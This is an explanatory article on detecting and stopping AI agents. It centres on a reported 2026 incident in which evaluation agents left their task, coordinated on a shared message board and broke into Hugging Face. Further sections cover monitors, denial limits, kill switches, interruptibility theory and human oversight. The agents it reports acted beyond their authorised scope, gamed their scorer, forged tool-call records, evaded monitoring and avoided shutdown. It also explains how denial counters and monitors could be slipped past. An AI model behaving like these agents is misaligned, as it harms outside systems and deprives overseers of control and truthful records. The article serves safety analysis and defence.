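| 27 June | A port sweep (a search for open network connections) inside OpenAI's research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
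| 5 July | An alert after Artifactory failed late on 4 July | Responders found that an intruder had administrator control of Artifactory | OpenAI shut the server down, revoked credentials and rebuilt it; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Several signals in Hugging Face's telemetry | A language model's triage helped to correlate them and expose an intrusion | Hugging Face cut off access and announced the intrusion on 16 July |
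| 19 July, 12:03 | Unusual identity-related calls by Artifactory accounts at OpenAI | Responders linked them to ExploitGym, but not yet to Hugging Face | OpenAI began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service | The two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident | OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running at all |

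### Why the first alerts didn't stop the agents

The port-sweep alert came two weeks before the breach, so slow detection can't explain the failure by itself. OpenAI doesn't say why the on-call staff let the run continue. They may have taken the port sweep for part of the task, because ExploitGym tells agents to attack software. The agents were still pursuing a passing score, so a monitor that checked only for goal drift might have found nothing wrong. A scope check would have worked better, because the task allowed agents to attack only one program, through one flaw, and that program wasn't Artifactory.

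Stopping that one run wouldn't have prevented the breach, which involved agents that OpenAI launched later. The company would also have had to keep the evaluation off until it closed the agents' routes to the internet.

The response on 5 July dealt with the server more than with the agents. Staff blocked the flaw the agents had exploited and brought a rebuilt Artifactory online at 01:16 on 6 July, which wiped the message board. But agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July and had a new message board that afternoon. They wrote their messages in folder names this time, instead of in files. A rule that looked for notes in files would have missed the new board, although it served the same purpose.

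The 19 July alert did lead responders to stop the runs, but they took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. Responders would have had to act more than twice as fast to prevent that. At 17:34, three minutes before the stop began, an agent captured a flag by solving its assigned challenge.

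When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer asking whether the intrusion affected its data, it didn't know that its own agents had broken in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, reports that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because of the attack.

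### How Hugging Face found the intrusion

Hugging Face had its own telemetry and a language model that helps separate real signals from everyday noise. It says that correlating those signals exposed the intrusion, but doesn't say what the signals were or how many false alerts the system produces. It couldn't read the agents' reasoning, and at first it didn't know which model they ran on.

Correlation can turn weak evidence into strong evidence. Suppose the odds of an intrusion on a given day are 1 to 100,000. Suppose also that three unusual events occur: a server reads passwords it doesn't need, a new device joins the private network, and a service account lists every server it can reach. If each event is 100 times as common during an intrusion as on a normal day, then

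odds after all three = (1 / 100,000) × 100 × 100 × 100 = 10 to 1

The probability of an intrusion is about 0.1% after one event, 9% after two and 91% after three. The events can come in any order, so this approach suits improvising agents better than matching a fixed sequence does. The calculation assumes that the events are independent, but a routine upgrade could cause all three.

Such signals remain useful because agents often use familiar methods. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the intruder used known techniques, though with new speed and autonomy. It recommends watching for machine accounts that behave like a very fast, tireless person. The unusual account activity that alerted OpenAI on 19 July was a signal of this kind.

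Hugging Face's detection came too late to prevent most of the harm. Agents first obtained data from inside a production worker at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. Once they could run code on one worker, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator or host-level access across several groups of servers. The last agent action that Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 on 13 July, about 58 hours after the agents first obtained data.

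Hugging Face's announcement doesn't give the time of its first alert, so we can't tell how much of the delay was time to detection (D) and how much was time to stop the agents (L). The company has since arranged for serious signals to page someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend may have slowed its response.

Much of the attack had ended by the time Hugging Face locked the agents out. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, including all the main coordinators it had identified. The investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, suspect an outside process ended the runs but don't know what it was.

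### One intrusion spread over hundreds of runs

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and groups them into about 6,280 clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily totals, which peaked at 7,677 actions on 11 July.

Much of the agents' work led nowhere. For example, they tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack with easier versions, and METR never saw this succeed. Hugging Face also had to separate real damage from decoy activity. A monitor that looks for a fixed sequence of steps has to find them among the failed attempts and decoys, and a cluster of two or three actions may contain only one of those steps.

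The steps were also spread across agents. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 joined the attack. The way into Hugging Face ran through several of their runs:

1. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them on the board.
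2. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private data. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it.
3. That afternoon, a third agent ran commands on a Hugging Face worker.
4. In the evening, an agent in a separate run read four files of results that the attack had placed in a public dataset.

The agent in step 4 never connected to the compromised workers. A monitor that read only that agent's run might have recorded little more than an agent opening public files.

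Applying the same rule to all the runs together would instead cause false alarms. Suppose there are 20,000 harmless runs, and each has a 1% chance of containing any given one of these four steps. If the steps occur independently, the chance that one run contains all four is 1 in 100 million. But about 200 runs will contain each step, so a rule that pools the runs will almost always find a match. To be useful, the pooled rule must also require a link between the steps, such as a credential that one agent posts and another uses.

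Ending one run also doesn't remove what the agent has shared. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. That agent then assigned work to many others. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access.

OpenAI could have identified some of the riskier runs before they started. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join. These facts could help a company decide which runs to monitor most closely, though they don't show that a particular agent will cheat.

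### What the agents wrote and what they forged

The agents' reasoning contained much clearer evidence than their individual actions did. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found that agents often acknowledged acting outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. A monitor that read these passages in time would have had good grounds to raise an alert.

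The agents' goals are less clear. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) described them as intensely focused on finding a solution to ExploitGym. METR concluded that most were trying to learn how the scorer worked. It had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The system classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

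A monitor wouldn't have needed to settle this question, because neither purpose gave the agents permission to enter Hugging Face's systems. Many of them also didn't need the attack. They had already worked out how to generate their flags, but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them, which OpenAI's version did not do.

OpenAI also could not count on one agent to report another. METR searched all its transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

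The tool-call records were less reliable than the reasoning. Agents developed a way to make the transcript show one command when they had run another. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". METR found forged tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%. All the cases it found were small tests, apparently aimed at fooling the automated scorer rather than human reviewers.

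A monitor that relied on such a record could approve a harmless command that never ran. To catch the forgery, a monitor could look for the agents' preparations, which did appear in their transcripts, or compare the transcript with telemetry from the machine. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless those logs differ from the transcripts that METR received.

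### OpenAI's tests in hindsight

OpenAI has since assessed how two of its monitors, neither of which covered these evaluations at the time, would have performed. In preliminary experiments, auto-review, the blocking monitor for Codex, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The chain-of-thought monitor that OpenAI now uses would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

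With a day's warning, even a response as slow as the one on 19 July would have ended the runs in time. But the team would also have had to judge the alert correctly, and the June alert had given it far more than a day's notice.

The auto-review result is harder to interpret because flagging most dangerous actions may not stop a large group. Suppose 700 agents each try the same decisive step once, and the reviewer has an independent 99% chance of blocking each attempt. On average, seven agents would succeed, and the chance of at least one success would be 99.9% (1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰). In this incident, one success could be enough, because the agent could post its method for the others.

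The same calculation favours a monitor that only has to raise an alarm. If it has a 1% chance of flagging each of 700 harmful runs, independently of the others, it has a 99.9% chance of flagging at least one. In practice its errors wouldn't be independent, since agents that share methods may all get past a monitor in the same way. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitor missed every run because it didn't cover the evaluation.

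Both tests also benefited from hindsight. OpenAI says it used lessons from the incident to improve its monitor's recall for a wider review of past runs. Its technical report doesn't say whether the monitor in the paging test had those improvements. Even if it didn't, the people running the test knew which runs mattered and what the agents had done. The report also doesn't say how many runs the auto-review test included, or what share of dangerous actions counts as "most".

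The largest gap is that OpenAI doesn't give a false positive rate for either test. Suppose the chain-of-thought monitor reads 100,000 harmless research runs a day and pages someone for 0.1% of them. Staff would receive 100 false pages a day, or about one every 14 minutes, and might dismiss a real one.

The real rate could be much lower, since OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents went months without giving a real run its highest severity rating. But hacking evaluations are harder to monitor, because agents that follow the rules also write about exploits and attack programs.

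OpenAI also reports that the filters on its customer products would have flagged the agents' responses in ExploitGym as unsafe. This is weak evidence that the filters could detect the intrusion, because they are designed to block dangerous hacking tasks and would probably also flag an agent that did exactly what the benchmark asked.

A fairer test would apply an unchanged monitor to every ExploitGym run from those weeks and to a large sample of ordinary research runs. Reviewers who didn't know which runs had contributed to the breach would then decide whether to stop each flagged run. This would measure false alerts and show whether staff were still likely to repeat their June mistake.

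### What the outside investigators could check

METR can't confirm these results, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from METR's investigation. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and anything after 13 July, including the response on 19 July. The agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later, so METR's investigation provides little information about the June alert.

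The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that sometimes went unnoticed for a while, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. METR found no sign that the investigating agents had lied, but isn't confident that it would have noticed if they had.

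Its data on the message board is more reliable. The investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly sampled messages to the exact actions that produced them. They estimate that their transcripts cover slightly over 90% of activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. But nearly all the transcripts came from agents that had used the board, so they can't be used to measure how often a monitor would wrongly flag an ordinary run.

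OpenAI's selection of transcripts also shows how much a search for known steps can miss. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. It later estimated that these contained only about 30% of the relevant agent activity. For the third visit, it searched for traces of the message board, whatever the agents had done there, and found 1,196 transcripts. The comparison isn't a controlled test, because OpenAI may have left some matches out of the first set, and the second search was possible only because investigators already knew where the board was.

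## How does an alert become a reliable stop?

An alert leads to a reliable stop only if a person or a program receives it, decides to act, halts the agent and deals with whatever the agent has left behind. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff received the alert but decided to let the run continue. Each step up to the halt adds to L, and the clean-up determines whether the stop lasts.

OpenAI still had trouble turning alerts into stops after the Hugging Face intrusion. On 20 September, monitors took 15 minutes to flag the agent that reached the internet through DNS queries. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but that the run stopped only after about two and a half hours. According to Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות*, which cites Fortune, a mechanism that should have stopped the training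 automatically didn't work, and engineers had to stop it by hand.

OpenAI's incidents in 2026 include a failure at every step:

| Step | What has to happen | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The alert reaches someone who can act, marked as urgent | Monitors rated some similar DNS escapes as less severe than they should have |
| Decision | Someone judges correctly whether to stop the agent | Some reviews assumed that an agent that got no answer had not reached the internet |
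| Halt | The run ends quickly | The automatic stop failed on 20 September |
| Clean-up | Nothing the agent left behind can carry on | On 29 July, staff shut down one more version of the July research model, six days after reporting the whole family shut down |

### Why a block is not an interruption

A blocked agent can look for another route, as Codex did when it switched download tools. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked that too and asked the user what to do. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped at a sandbox limit and returned to the user, but its long-running model often kept trying, including by looking for a way out of the sandbox.

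Ending every run at its first denial would be expensive. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions in auto mode include at least one. Claude Code and Codex step in only after several:

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Denials in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Denials overall | 20 in a session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn |
| What the harness then does | Asks the user, or ends the process if no user is present | Aborts the turn |

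These limits rarely end harmless runs. If errors are independent, auto mode's false positive rate of 0.4% per call gives about a 0.006% chance of three false denials in a row somewhere in a 1,000-call run (998 × 0.004³). The chance would be higher if errors cluster.

A persistent agent can stay under the limits, though. OpenAI notes that any review that doesn't end in a denial resets Codex's count of consecutive denials. An agent that makes one forbidden request in every six would never get more than nine denials in 50 reviews, so it could continue indefinitely. Claude Code would stop the same agent at its 20th denial, but that may be too late. If the judge misses 17% of harmful attempts, an agent that makes 20 independent attempts has a 98% chance of getting at least one through.

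A harness could give more weight to what the agent was trying to do. Three denied attempts to reach the same customer table with different tools are more worrying than three unrelated mistakes, but neither company's published rule distinguishes between the two.

### OpenAI's rules after July

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the company's new rules for responding to monitors. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If a critical security boundary has likely been violated, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In its technical report, OpenAI added that it was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the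 page.

The pause rule stops a run unless someone can show that nothing is wrong, whereas in June the run continued unless someone found a reason to stop it. The June responders had confirmed that agents were using Artifactory as a route through the network, so they could hardly have called the alert false.

Suppose the rules had applied to the alert of 19 July, and staff had used all the time allowed:

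| Time (UTC) | Minutes after the alert | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | 0 | A security tool detects unusual account activity |
| 12:33 | 30 | Latest time for notice under the new goal |
| 13:03 | 60 | Latest time for a pause under the new rule |
| 14:43 | 160 | Agents read 956 secrets |
| 15:59 | 236 | Agents gain full control of the machine beneath their container |
| 16:48 | 285 | An agent creates an administrator account |
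| 17:37 | 334 | Responders actually begin stopping the runs |

In OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face breach, the new monitors alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A pause at 13:03 would have come 100 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

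An agent can still do a lot in an hour. At 04:38 on 11 July, agents got a Hugging Face server to disclose its settings, and within 26 minutes the company's live credentials were on the agents' message board. The agents took 7,677 actions that day, or about 5.3 a minute. At that rate, they would take about 320 actions in the hour the rules allow and about 1,800 in the time OpenAI took on 19 July.

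The September run also shows that a written rule may not produce a fast stop. OpenAI had published the pause rule a month earlier. If the alert counted as critical, the run continued well past the limit, even though a person was looking at it within 20 minutes of the escape.

### Where the stop has to act

OpenAI announced a faster mechanism, Control Room, on 9 November. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that Control Room gives every research job an ID, which the job attaches to each request it sends to a model. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room before it answers. Once someone stops a job, Control Room refuses its requests and the model produces nothing more for it.

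Output can continue for up to 35 seconds after the stop order, because the servers briefly store earlier permissions to cope with the traffic. At the agents' busiest rate in July, that delay would allow about three more actions. But the PocketOS agent deleted a database in nine seconds, so even this stop would have come too late to prevent the deletion.

Raj reports that OpenAI put the check in the model servers because researchers write their own job code and change it often. A stop that relied on that code could fail whenever someone edited the code. The servers have only a few code paths, so one check covers every job. If Control Room fails, the servers reject all research requests, which would halt the company's research instead of leaving agents unsupervised.

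Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA* says that a monitoring model can stop a job without waiting for a person if the case is serious enough. This would remove human delay from L, but every false alert rated that serious would end a job. OpenAI also runs agents and scripts that search for model servers operating outside Control Room. Clubic notes that no independent body has published a check of the system or its 35-second limit.

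Stopping the model doesn't stop everything it has started. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) points out that the job's own code keeps running after the model falls silent. A complete stop therefore has to act in several places:

| Where the stop acts | What it ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The run's next tool call | Commands already running, and helper agents with their own loops |
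| Model servers | All further output for the job | Programs the agent has already started |
| Credentials | Access through the keys that staff revoke | Access through keys that staff don't know about |
| Network | Connections out of the environment | Work inside it, and copies elsewhere |

The July agents left something behind in nearly all of these places. They installed a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. If someone had stopped the agent that wrote the script, the script would still have been waiting for commands from any other agent that could write to the dataset. On 9 July, agents obtained access tokens for Artifactory that were valid for a year. Until someone replaced the signing key that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, deleting administrator accounts would not have kept later agents out.

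Revoking a key while an agent is still running gives it another error to work around, so it is probably safer to stop the model first, or to do both at once.

A stop also has to reach every copy, including the agents that shared the message board. OpenAI says it is developing tools to halt evaluations across the company by type of job, type of agent or task, so responders don't have to find each run.

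Few organisations can act in all four places. A company that uses someone else's model can stop its own harness and revoke its own keys. Hugging Face, as the victim, could only close its accounts and its network while the agents kept running at OpenAI.

### Stops that don't need the agent's consent

The simplest way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop, and this often works. In a preliminary test, OpenAI ran agents on ExploitGym with the instructions and harness from its Codex product. Their tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. But a large group of agents can do harm even if only a few disobey.

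*Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) measured how agents respond to advice during a run. It tested 1,350 runs on software bugs, most of them with a monitor that sent the agent a reminder or more detailed advice when the agent seemed stuck on an unproductive approach. After a correct warning, agents made a substantive change between 61.6% and 90.9% of the time, depending on the model and the form of advice. Although these agents had no reason to resist, at least one correct warning in eleven produced no substantive change.

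Agents have also interfered with shutdown directly. Antena 3's *Cercetatorii susțin ca Chatgpt o3 a ocolit oprirea sa într-un test controlat* reports on a 2025 test by Palisade Research, a company that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems. OpenAI's o3 model avoided being switched off in 7 of 100 runs, despite an instruction to allow it. Punto Informatico's *Agenti di OpenAI hanno disattivato il sistema di monitoraggio* also covers the two OpenAI agents described earlier, which switched off alerts or monitoring during ordinary work. The agent therefore shouldn't have access to the alerting system or the switch, whatever its motives.

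### Learners that don't avoid the button

An agent can also learn to resist interruptions. If it loses reward each time an operator presses a red button, it may learn to disable the button. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) looked for learning methods that would teach an agent neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them.

In their theory, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's choice of action with the operator's. Suppose an agent can take either of two routes. Route A earns 10 points if the agent finishes it, but an operator stops half of those attempts, which then earn nothing. Route B always earns 8. Two standard learning rules adjust the agent's estimate of a route toward different targets:

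Sarsa target = r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning target = r + γ · max over actions a of Q(s′, a)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, Q is the estimated value of taking an action there, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Sarsa's update uses a′, the action that actually follows, even if the operator forced it. With γ = 1, Sarsa comes to value route A at 5 and learns to prefer route B, which avoids the operator. Q-learning's update uses the best available action instead, so it values route A at 10 and keeps choosing it however often the operator steps in.

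Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa needs only a small change. The modified Sarsa updates its estimate using an action the agent would have chosen, rather than the forced one. They also showed that a designer could make even an idealised, uncomputable learner safely interruptible in any deterministic environment that a computer can simulate.

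The result is narrower than the phrase "red button" suggests. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, describes it as one part of corrigibility, the wider problem of building an agent that lets its makers correct it. The proofs concern what an agent learns from being interrupted. A language model's weights usually don't change during a run, but the model can still work out that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing, and act on that without ever having been stopped. The proofs also assume that the button works, so they don't apply if an agent breaks it while pursuing something else.

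If developers score every interrupted run as a failure during training, a model may learn to avoid whatever led to the interruption, either by behaving better or by hiding from the monitor. But an agent that doesn't take interruptions into account has no reason to leave its work in a state that someone else could safely take over.

### How people use the power to stop

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how often people interrupt Claude Code. New users, with around 10 sessions, interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. Experienced users also let the agent run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. Experienced users seem to have moved from checking every step to watching the agent and stepping in.

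The most common reason for these interruptions, at 32%, was to give Claude missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Most weren't emergency stops, and none of the five reasons Anthropic lists is preventing harm. The study therefore shows that people will stop an agent they are watching, but not how often they stop a dangerous action in time.

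Watching gets harder as runs get longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% exceeded 45 minutes by early January 2026. Claude paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These pauses are useful when an agent detects its own uncertainty, but the agent that deleted thirty backups detected none.

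Asking people to approve each action works badly too. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't protecting their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the study to support making auto mode the default. However, neither caveat easily explains the decline during a session.

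In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Some of those rejections are surely about design rather than danger, but people are still more likely to think about one question covering a whole plan than about the fiftieth request to run a command.

Srikumar and Nguyen report a similar problem among security analysts, who receive thousands of alerts a day. They also report that 71% of those working in security operations centres experience burnout. OpenAI's pause rule could add to the load. At 20 minutes each, disproving the 100 false pages a day imagined earlier would take more than 33 hours of work a day. Unless several people share that work, harmless runs will pause because nobody has cleared them in time.

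### Stopping halfway

Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause damage. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and deletes each original once it has copied it. If a harness stops the agent after 6,000 records, neither database is complete, and any program that uses the old one may fail. If the agent instead copied all the records and checked the copies before deleting any originals, there would be a complete database whenever it was stopped, though this takes more storage.

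The cost of a stop also affects how sure a monitor has to be. Let p be the probability that an alert is true, V the damage a stop would prevent, and S the cost of stopping a harmless run. Stopping is worthwhile when

p · V > (1 − p) · S, or equivalently p > S / (S + V)

Suppose a harmful run would take 200 hours to repair. If a false stop destroys eight hours of work, stopping on every alert is worthwhile only when more than 3.8% of alerts are true. If the harness can pause the run and resume it with only half an hour lost, the threshold falls to 0.25%. In the earlier example, 1.8% of alerts were true, so pausing on every alert would be worthwhile but ending the run would not.

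Restoring a snapshot, as Caper does, helps only with actions that a harness can reverse. Anthropic estimates from nearly a million tool calls that 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a 200-call run would contain 1.6 irreversible calls on average, so a harness might hold just those for approval and let the rest run.

Repairing an intrusion takes much longer than halting it. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used for messages. The account created at 16:48 the day before had lasted about eight hours, including more than seven after the stop began. OpenAI also rebuilt the affected cluster from scratch. Responders have to preserve evidence before they wipe anything, and delay makes this harder because agents can delete evidence first. At 17:11 on 19 July,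 26 minutes before the stop began, agents deleted some of the workloads and storage they had created.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require some of this for high-risk AI systems. People must be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to intervene or use a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to trust the system too much. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An ordinary coding agent would probably fall outside both groups.

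### Limits that need no detection

Some limits work even if nobody notices anything wrong. An agent without a network connection can't upload a customer table, and one with read-only credentials can't delete a backup. In the PocketOS case, the agent's call would have failed if its token had lacked permission to delete, and no alert or decision would have been needed within nine seconds.

Such limits must also cover indirect routes, like the one through Artifactory in July. OpenAI had given many jobs the same Artifactory credentials, and the agents used them to post messages to one another without breaking in. Mediafax reports that after the September escape, OpenAI added blocks at two independent levels and restricted DNS queries to a short list of domains and record types.

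These measures can delay work and take effort to maintain. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring, and on 18 August many jobs involving its Astra models were still waiting to move to the new environments. The company says the work caused great cost and delay. Anthropic describes sandboxes for everyday users as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

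People who find limits too tight often remove them. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox, which allows almost anything. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. A slightly looser sandbox that people leave switched on may therefore protect them better than a strict one. OpenAI's design relies on this compromise. With a reviewer at the boundary, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than when a person must approve each request.

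Srikumar and Nguyen object that relying on limits alone assumes the designer can predict how an agent will fail. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have planned for agents using a package server as a message board. But when a monitor does detect a failure, limits can allow more time to respond, because they leave the agent fewer routes to take before someone stops it.
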